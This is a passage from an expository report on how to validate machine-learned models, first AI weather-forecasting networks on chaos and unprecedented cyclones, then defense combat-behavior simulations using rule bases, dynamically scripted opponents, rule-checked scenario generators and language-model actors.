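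Selz and Craig see no sign that the failure matters for daily forecasting. Real starting errors are about a thousand times larger than the ones they tested, and networks simulate the growth of large errors well. But Pangu-Weather would badly mislead someone deciding whether to pay for better weather satellites, because its results imply that better observations could extend forecasts without limit.

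Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that lacking the butterfly effect helps the networks' forecasts. Training data leave out small, fast motions, so a network learns their average influence on the weather without the errors they cause. In a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a network trained on complete data showed error growth like the butterfly effect but predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than one trained on coarse data. They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, whose 24-hour network had no butterfly effect and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while its 1-hour network showed much faster error growth and was useful for only 2.0 days. The Pangu-Weather comparison is weaker evidence because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times as often, which gives its own errors more chances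 to build up.

They also trained networks to predict the weather backward. Physical equations run backward fail quickly because friction and mixing can't be undone, but a network trained on ERA5 remained useful for 6.5 days into the past. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that such disagreements with a numerical model do not by themselves prove a network wrong. This is a fair objection to the butterfly test, where the referent is itself a simulation because nobody can disturb the real atmosphere by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. The objection is weaker against Bonavita's findings, because weak vertical motion also shows up as typhoons that are too shallow.

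Pangu-Weather passed Hakim and Masanam's four experiments in the same year that it failed the tests in the other two studies, so its successes did not predict those failures. A general checklist could not have produced the butterfly test, which exists because the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described the effect in 1969 and others spent decades working out its stages.

### A forecast of a storm stronger than any in training

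A physics-based model can produce a hurricane stronger than any on record if conditions allow it. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network can do the same. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. The researchers removed strong storms from FourCastNet's training data, then tested the network on some of the strongest.

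The researchers prepared five training sets from 1979 to 2015 and trained 25 networks, five on each set from different random starts. Training each network took about a week on four graphics processors. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, which corresponds roughly to Category 5, the highest on the hurricane scale.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
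|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong tropical cyclones | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones (Category 3 to 5), also a quarter of the data | Failed |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific only | Some skill in the western Pacific |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

The set with a random quarter removed makes the experiment convincing because it shows that having less data did not cause the failure.

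Hurricane Lee's winds, for example, strengthened by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on strong cyclones showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every forecast from the networks trained without them, the storm first weakened and then stayed above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on these forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and seen no sign that anything was wrong. Across all 20 storms, none of these networks' 5,100 forecasts realistically reached the observed pressure. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

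The usual scores did not reveal the problem, because all the networks in the first three rows did about equally well on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the strongest storms.

A record of the training data might not have revealed it either. Sun and colleagues removed tropical cyclones with central pressures below 988 hPa, but storms outside the tropics often have pressures that low, and these stayed in the data. A reviewer who checked the range of pressures would have found it covered. The remaining storms didn't help because temperature contrasts drive them, whereas heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm. A reviewer would have had to know about this difference to judge coverage.

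The results were more encouraging when training left out strong cyclones from only one ocean basin. Without those from the western Pacific, the network still made many of the test storms there intensify properly, and for 3 of 13 it did about as well as with the full data. It had apparently learned from similar cyclones elsewhere. By analogy, radar trials over one sea might support predictions for another if the same physics governs both, but a larger number of trials on a different kind of target might not help at all.

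Sun and colleagues also checked the balance of forces in a cyclone:

g × slope of the pressure surface = V²/r + f·V,

where V is the wind around the center and r the distance from it. FourCastNet violated this balance within about 200 km of the center whether or not its training had included strong cyclones. The network that forecast Lee fairly well was no more consistent with the law than the one that failed. Forcing networks to obey it might be worthwhile for other reasons, but it probably wouldn't let them predict storms stronger than those in their data.

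This experiment tested only FourCastNet. Sun and colleagues expect other networks to behave similarly because those networks learn in much the same way, and think anyone who claims otherwise should have to prove it.

### Record-breaking weather since 2025

Weather networks have also done worse than physics-based models on some real extremes. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), which examined storms from 2020 to 2024, Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse when a typhoon made a rare sudden turn, as Khanun did in 2023. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) states its main finding in its title. Because records are rare, a network can forecast them badly and still have a good average score, as with rare drones in a representative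 set of radar trials.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) uses Dubai's extreme rainfall of 2024 to argue that networks can forecast weather that is unprecedented in one region by learning from similar events in others. This real case supports the finding about ocean basins.

Newer models have improved considerably. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. Their developers had trained them further on ECMWF's more recent operational data. After this training, the models' relation between wind and pressure matched the new data, but their range of storm strengths stayed close to that of ERA5. Nobody could have determined from the list of datasets which of the two would change.

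WeatherNext Cyclones seems to have dealt with the shortage of strong storms more directly. Its developers trained it on a worldwide database of historical cyclones and ordinary weather data. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), its forecasts of track, strength and size for storms from 2023 to 2025 were as good as those leading operational models made at least a day later. It can also produce 1,000 possible forecasts at once, which captures rare outcomes better than the usual 50. The improvement is large enough to make the older comparisons a poor guide to what the best networks can do with cyclones. These results don't show whether a network can predict a storm stronger than any in its data, since testing that requires withholding storms from training.

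Researchers may be able to create the missing storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting conditions that would make it hit the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Such cases could be useful for training and emergency planning, but as test answers they are only as reliable as the model that produced them.

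### What looking inside has contributed

Interpretability has played a smaller part than these outside tests. The most useful technique so far calculates how a forecast would change with each part of the starting state, much as Brenowitz and Bretherton did with their convection network. Selz and Craig cite a sensitivity analysis of the cyclone Xynthia by Baño-Medina and others as evidence that most networks reproduce the large-scale disturbances that grow fastest. Hakim and Agrawal's search for a new path for Fiona also relied on this technique.

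For forecasters, this supports using networks to produce ensembles, because the spread between forecasts should grow realistically when the starting errors are of normal size. It might also help them identify the distant weather that a dangerous storm depends on. But a sensitivity map describes the response around one forecast. Selz and Craig still call AI systems largely black boxes and trust conventional models more for questions about predictability.

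### Daily checks against the weather

Agencies can tolerate these gaps because forecasters soon learn whether a forecast was right. AIFS makes four forecasts a day, and the IFS runs alongside it for comparison. The first operational version of AIFS had a problem with its rain forecasts, and ECMWF released a corrected version six months later. People who simulate battles for a military program usually never find out what the right result was.

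Even in meteorology, the daily check is weakest for the most dangerous weather, because it is rare. Sun and colleagues found only 20 storms in six years that met their definition of Category 5, about three a year worldwide. Longer forecasts also take longer to check. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes experimental ECMWF forecasts that extend six weeks ahead, so each takes six weeks to check in full, and the forecast periods overlap.

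The networks also still depend on physics-based models, which helped produce their training data and usually supply the starting state for each forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports real-time trials of a system that works directly from observations, without that starting state. If agencies retired their physics-based models, they could still compare the networks' forecasts with the weather that followed, but they would lose the second forecast that can reveal a problem before a storm arrives.

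A defense program could get some of the same benefit for a learned radar component by recording the component's predictions before every routine exercise and comparing them with the ranges at which the radar then detected each aircraft. It could do the same with predictions from the fourth-root law. Over a few years, this would produce far more evidence than a single set of trials, though mostly about friendly aircraft in peacetime.

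## Combat behavior models with no physical law behind them

Weather researchers can check a neural network against the known balance of forces in a cyclone, but there is no comparable equation for when a fighter pilot breaks off an attack or how a crowd reacts to soldiers. Defense simulations have modeled pilots, commanders and crowds for decades without a settled theory, so reviewers often examined the models' written rules instead, which a learned behavior model may not have.

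### Reviewing rules instead of a theory

Many simulated decision-makers are knowledge-based models, programs that choose actions using stored rules. A rule for a commander might be to attack if surprise is possible and the enemy is not too strong. In *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, Davis (1992) argued that in most cases reviewers cannot validate such a model by comparing it with the real system, even in principle. Instead, they have to check whether the rules reflect what experts know, make sense together and respect physical limits.

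Davis describes how the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organization, evaluated a command and control model. The reviewers asked whether the model included every point at which someone has to decide, and whether each point included every factor that could affect the decision. They also asked whether there was a rule for every state of every factor, and whether the rules matched expert judgment.

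In a hypothetical rule base, a pilot attacks or turns away depending on whether a missile is approaching, whether fuel is low, whether the wingman is still flying, and whether the enemy is at short, medium or long range. These factors give 24 combinations, and an instructor could read a rule for each in an hour. The instructor might object that the rules send a pilot with little fuel on a long chase, or that they ignore how many missiles the pilot has left. Software can find combinations that have no rule. With 20 yes-or-no factors there would be over a million combinations, too many to read, but an expert could still dispute any single rule.

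The rule base is, in effect, the conceptual model. Davis thought reviewing the conceptual model separately from the program was becoming less appropriate, partly because reviewers can read some high-level languages as easily as a paper design. His view is reasonable for a list of if-then rules, but not for a network's weights.

A rule base is a weaker guide to untested conditions than a theory. Physics explains why the fourth-root law holds for a small drone, but no physical law explains why pilots turn away at 40 km. A reviewer who approves that rule for today's missiles learns little about how pilots will react to faster ones.

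Reviewers of rules also depend heavily on experts, and Davis warned that experts often give misleading accounts of their own decisions. A commander may describe a careful, rational process in an interview but follow a very simple pattern when tired and short of time in a real operation. Most experts have never faced many of the situations that a simulation covers. Davis himself relied on theory and logic and used experts mostly for spot checks.

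Davis also recommended comparing a model's choices with experts' choices over a planned set of cases, preferably under nearly real conditions, and watching experts in field exercises. These tests rely on what experts do rather than what they say, and they would also work for a neural network.

Irregular warfare models require a wider range of experts because the local population plays a large part. According to *Best Practices for DoD Model Validation*, modeling how combatants and local people affect each other requires knowledge from several social sciences, and DoD will have to adapt its usual VV&A techniques. An economist and an anthropologist may disagree about why villagers help insurgents, whereas radar engineers will agree about the fourth-root law. If the modeler has written down the assumptions, reviewers can at least see which explanation the model uses.

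### Who approves a simulated enemy

The Department of Defense handles part of this problem by designating who judges. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final judgment about foreign forces. Under the current DoD instruction, the heads of the services and other parts of the department do so for their own forces in simulations that several organizations share.

Relying on intelligence analysts is sensible, since they probably know more about foreign doctrine than a simulation developer does. But they offer judgments rather than measurements, and Davis noted that intelligence estimates may vary widely and come with little explanation.

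When an enemy pilot's behavior is written as rules, an analyst can compare each rule with what the agency knows about that air force. With a neural network, the analyst mostly has to watch the simulated aircraft fly and judge whether it looks right. A network that plays both sides would be even harder to approve. The agency would judge how it plays the enemy, and a US service would judge how it plays a friendly force. Both behaviors would come from the same weights, so retraining to correct one could change the other after it had been approved.

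### Opponents that learn by choosing among written rules

*Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a doctoral thesis on virtual opponents for fighter pilots, describes the usual way to build them. A training specialist specifies the behavior that a lesson needs. An expert on the real forces adds details such as the type of missile. A programmer turns the specification into code, and all three validate the result. The specification serves as a conceptual model, although Toubman doesn't call it one. The process is slow. Toubman also cites an estimate that developers reuse only 10% to 15% of behavior models, so reviewers keep having to check new ones.

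Machine learning could speed this up, but Toubman recounts Petty's 2003 warning that automatically generated opponents may violate the doctrine of the force they represent or react faster than any human could.

Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Adaptation of Air Combat Behaviour*, reduce this risk with a method called dynamic scripting. Experts first describe an aircraft's behavior as a finite-state machine, a set of states such as "patrol" and "approach" with conditions for moving between them. They then write alternative versions of some states. For example, the aircraft might patrol between two points or around a triangle. Learning proceeds as follows:

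1. The program gives every version of every state a weight.
2. Before each simulated fight, it picks one version of each state at random, favoring those with higher weights.
3. If the aircraft's team wins, the versions it used gain 50 points. Otherwise they lose 25.
4. The program repeats this for the next fight with the new weights.

In a hypothetical example, two versions of a state both start with a weight of 100. If the team wins using the first version, that version's weight rises to 150, and the program will pick it 60% of the time in the next fight.

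The opponents in the 2016 experiment had ten states and eight alternative versions, or 18 rules in all, so each aircraft had at most 256 possible behavior models. An expert can review the whole set of possibilities before training by reading the 18 rules, as with the radar network that can only produce power laws. Training only determines which rules the aircraft uses, and the expert can read the resulting short list too. The method's main limitation is that it cannot produce a maneuver that nobody wrote.

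However, rules that look reasonable when read one at a time can still produce faulty behavior when they run together. When Toubman tried loose scripts of rules without states, a simulated aircraft that was attacking one opponent while under attack from another sometimes switched back and forth between attack and defense, because small movements by its opponents kept triggering different rules. This was one reason for using finite-state machines, in which only one state is active at a time.

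### How instructor pilots rated the learned behavior

Toubman's thesis compares learned opponents with expert-written ones. It starts from four expert-written models, each controlling a group of four enemy aircraft. Toubman split these models into their states, removed duplicates, and added variants with changed values, such as a turn in the opposite direction. The simulated aircraft then learned over 40 fights against opponents in one starting formation and 40 against opponents in another. Toubman kept the variant with the highest weight from each set. Four such runs produced four learned models, each paired with an expert-written model that used the same starting formation.

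All eight models were readable, but Toubman could not tell from reading them whether they would behave alike. Sixteen active Dutch F-16 pilots and one former pilot therefore flew against them in a simulator, in teams of four, without knowing which models were which. Five other F-16 pilots, all qualified weapons instructors, watched recordings of two teams and rated the enemy's behavior on nine items, each from 1 (never, or strongly disagree) to 5 (always, or strongly agree). Most items received 28 ratings for the expert-written models and 24 for the learned ones.

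An ordinary significance test would not have suited this comparison, because failing to find a difference does not show that two things are alike. Toubman instead used a pair of one-sided tests. These start by assuming that the average ratings differ by at least some margin δ, and look for evidence that the difference is smaller. The margin was

δ = 4.58·s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is the average number of ratings per group. It ranged from 0.59 to 1.00 points. The last column below applies a fixed margin of half a point instead, using the confidence intervals that Toubman reports.

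| What the instructors rated | Expert-written | Learned | Toubman's result | Alike within half a point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced the pilots to change their plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | Equivalent | Not shown |
| Forced them to change how they used missiles | 2.07 | 2.33 | Equivalent | Not shown |
| Came close enough to affect their tactics | 3.18 | 3.92 | Different | Not shown |
| Threatened them while they fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | Undecided | Not shown |
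| Responded to their positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | Equivalent | Yes |
| Responded to the reach of their missiles | 2.75 | 3.33 | Different | Not shown |
| Flew in a physically realistic way | 3.82 | 3.70 | Equivalent | Yes |
| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | Equivalent | Yes |
| Tested the pilots' tactical skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | Equivalent | Narrowly missed |

Toubman concludes that the learned models are valid "to a moderate extent", which is fair but depends on a generous margin. The formula widens the margin when ratings are fewer or more scattered, which makes the test easier to pass. It would be better to set the margin in advance, based on how large a difference would matter to a trainee. If a training specialist would accept a difference of no more than half a point, the learned models pass on three of the nine points instead of six.

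The comparison was also favorable to the learned models, because Toubman had assembled them from pieces of the expert-written ones and small variations on those pieces. Equivalence means only that the learned models are about as good as the expert-written ones, which their developers had not fully validated.

The study is most informative about expert judgment. Toubman and four former instructor pilots first tried to list observable events that would mark an opponent's behavior as good or bad. They could not find satisfactory ones, so they asked raters how often they saw each type of behavior and let them apply their own standards. Some raters found it difficult to rely on their own insight instead of measurable quantities. Overall, the raters agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency.

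The experts were highly qualified and were judging their own profession, yet neither they nor the researchers could state exactly what they were looking for. Other reviewers cannot dispute an unwritten standard, so expert ratings of behavior can support a decision to use a model, but they do not replace a review of its assumptions.

### What a neural network would have lost

The instructors watched recordings and did not review the rules, so Toubman could have run the same study on a neural network, perhaps with similar ratings. But with a neural network, nobody could have checked before training that every available maneuver was acceptable. Toubman and colleagues argue that people who use behavior models need to verify that the models follow doctrine, and that neural networks are often hard to understand and edit.

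The readable format also makes faults easier to fix. One instructor said that several learned maneuvers were interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to bring no direct tactical advantage. With a finite-state machine, a programmer can find the state that produced such a maneuver and replace it. With a network, the programmer would probably have to retrain it and then check whether any other behavior had changed.

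Toubman credits the rule format with making the models readable, but leaves it to future research to ask whether experts agree. It is uncertain how much instructors would use this advantage, because a rule that is readable to a programmer can still mean little to a pilot.

Some developers are replacing scripted opponents with learned ones. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a combat simulator that tests military plans against an opponent with a learned world model, a network that predicts how the situation will develop. The opponent uses these predictions to decide where to defend and fire. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that traditional rule-based simulations are easy to interpret, but object that the rules cover too few situations.

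Training counts errors about valuable units more heavily than errors about other units, so somebody has to state how valuable each type of unit is. This would help a reviewer, because an officer could dispute those values without knowing anything about neural networks. The officer still could not read what the network had learned about how those units move, and the opponent acts on the network's predictions of that movement.

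### Checking learned scenarios against written rules

A developer who cannot fully specify a system's behavior may still be able to specify what it must never do. *Learning and Structurally Validating Simulation Scenario Continuations in Dynamic Graph Systems* (Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo, 2026) uses such rules to check scenarios from a learned generator. Two of the researchers work at Italy's School of Advanced Defense Studies, but the experiment uses abstract systems. Each system has parts whose condition varies between 0 and 1, and links that show which parts depend on which.

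The generator is a diffusion model trained on data from an ordinary simulator. Given the first part of a scenario, it produces many possible continuations by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. A separate program then checks each continuation against rules that the generator never receives. Some rules limit values and sudden changes, require events to happen in the right order, and prevent incompatible conditions, such as maintenance and service at the same time. Others state that a part cannot work much better than the parts it depends on.

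In a small system with 9 parts and 16 links, only 0.3% of the continuations broke a rule. In a larger one with 15 parts and 37 links, 15.6% did, almost always by violating a dependency. The generator had the same design and training procedure in both cases, so its good record on the small system was a poor guide to the larger one. The researchers tried several ways of dealing with the invalid scenarios in the larger system:

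| Treatment | Invalid share afterwards | Effect on the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | All kept |
| Discard any that break a rule | 0% | 84.4% kept |
| Give less weight to worse violations | 14.9% | All kept, with nearly equal weights |
| Repair the violations automatically | 0.002% | All kept, but some altered |

Reducing the weights achieved little because the penalties were too mild. Discarding scenarios that break a rule is the most dependable treatment here, but it can distort an analyst's estimate of how likely an outcome is. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 scenarios and the defender loses in 200 of them. If 100 of those defeats and 56 of the other scenarios break a rule, discarding them leaves 844 scenarios, of which 100 are defeats. The estimated chance of losing falls from 20% to 12%, perhaps only because the generator handles defeats badly. Romei de Socio and colleagues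 recognize this kind of problem and recommend assessing the probabilities separately from the rules.

The method helps with conceptual model validation because reviewers can read and dispute every rule, and developers can add a rule without retraining the generator. In a military version, one rule might be that an air defense battery cannot aim without a working radar or data from another radar. Such rules are like the list of required properties for a radar network, but they apply to whole scenarios.

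The program can only check rules that somebody has written. The researchers knew their simulator's structure, so they knew which dependencies to include. For a battle, people can list many physical limits and supply requirements, but they know much less about when a unit will surrender. A scenario in which every unit surrenders after an hour could satisfy every rule about fuel, radar and ammunition. The method therefore helps much less with reviewing human behavior than with checking the parts of a combat simulation that engineers already understand.

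### Language models as simulated actors

Developers can also give a language model a role and let it decide what to do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies compete on published test scores. Language models play the companies, a regulator and investors, while ordinary rules govern the customers and the scoring. The simulation has little to do with combat, but the researchers organize their validation around Sargent's activities, so it shows what developers can offer reviewers when the actors are language models.

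For conceptual model validation, the most useful item is a rating of each structural assumption as calibrated, anchored or stipulated. For example, the researchers anchored the difference between public and hidden tests in correlations from real test data. They stipulated how much each test depends on abilities such as reasoning or coding, although every score in the simulation depends on those numbers. A reviewer with limited time could start with the stipulated assumptions. Defense programs could add these ratings with little effort, and they would improve the list of assumptions that current rules require.

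The simulation's code also controls what each actor can see. A company knows the public scores and its own plans, but not its rivals' true abilities. In a combat simulation, the code would similarly keep a commander from seeing hidden enemy units, and a reviewer could verify that without examining the language model.

However, the rating covers the world around the actors, not how a language model weighs profit against safety when it sets a budget. Dave and colleagues address this problem indirectly by replacing the language models with simple written rules and rerunning the simulation. Their main question is whether hiding a test's contents brings its scores closer to customers' satisfaction. With language models, hiding the contents narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests and widened it on three. With written rules, it narrowed the gap on nine. The gap changed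 in the same direction in both versions on 12 of the 13 tests.

Replacing language-model actors with written rules is a good way to test whether a conclusion depends on assumptions that nobody can read. Here the conclusion mostly did not, partly because the actors had little influence on the result. In the runs with written rules, the change in scoring alone accounted for 93% to 96% of the effect. The choice of actor did matter in a smaller comparison, where the two versions disagreed about whether the market would become more or less concentrated. The swap cannot show which version was right or what the language models had assumed.

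A defense program could check a study that uses a language-model commander by rerunning it with a commander that follows written doctrine. If both versions lead to the same conclusion, reviewers have less reason to worry about the language model's hidden assumptions. If they do not, the program needs evidence that the language model can be trusted on that question, and realistic-looking battles would not be enough.

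Language models also produce written reasons for their decisions, which Dave and colleagues use to examine the actors' strategies. An officer could dispute a stated reason much as an instructor disputes a rule. But Davis's warning about experts applies here, because a plausible explanation may not describe how the decision came about. Unlike a written rule, a stated reason also doesn't determine what a simulated commander will do when the same conditions recur, so a language model that explains a retreat may choose to attack the next time.
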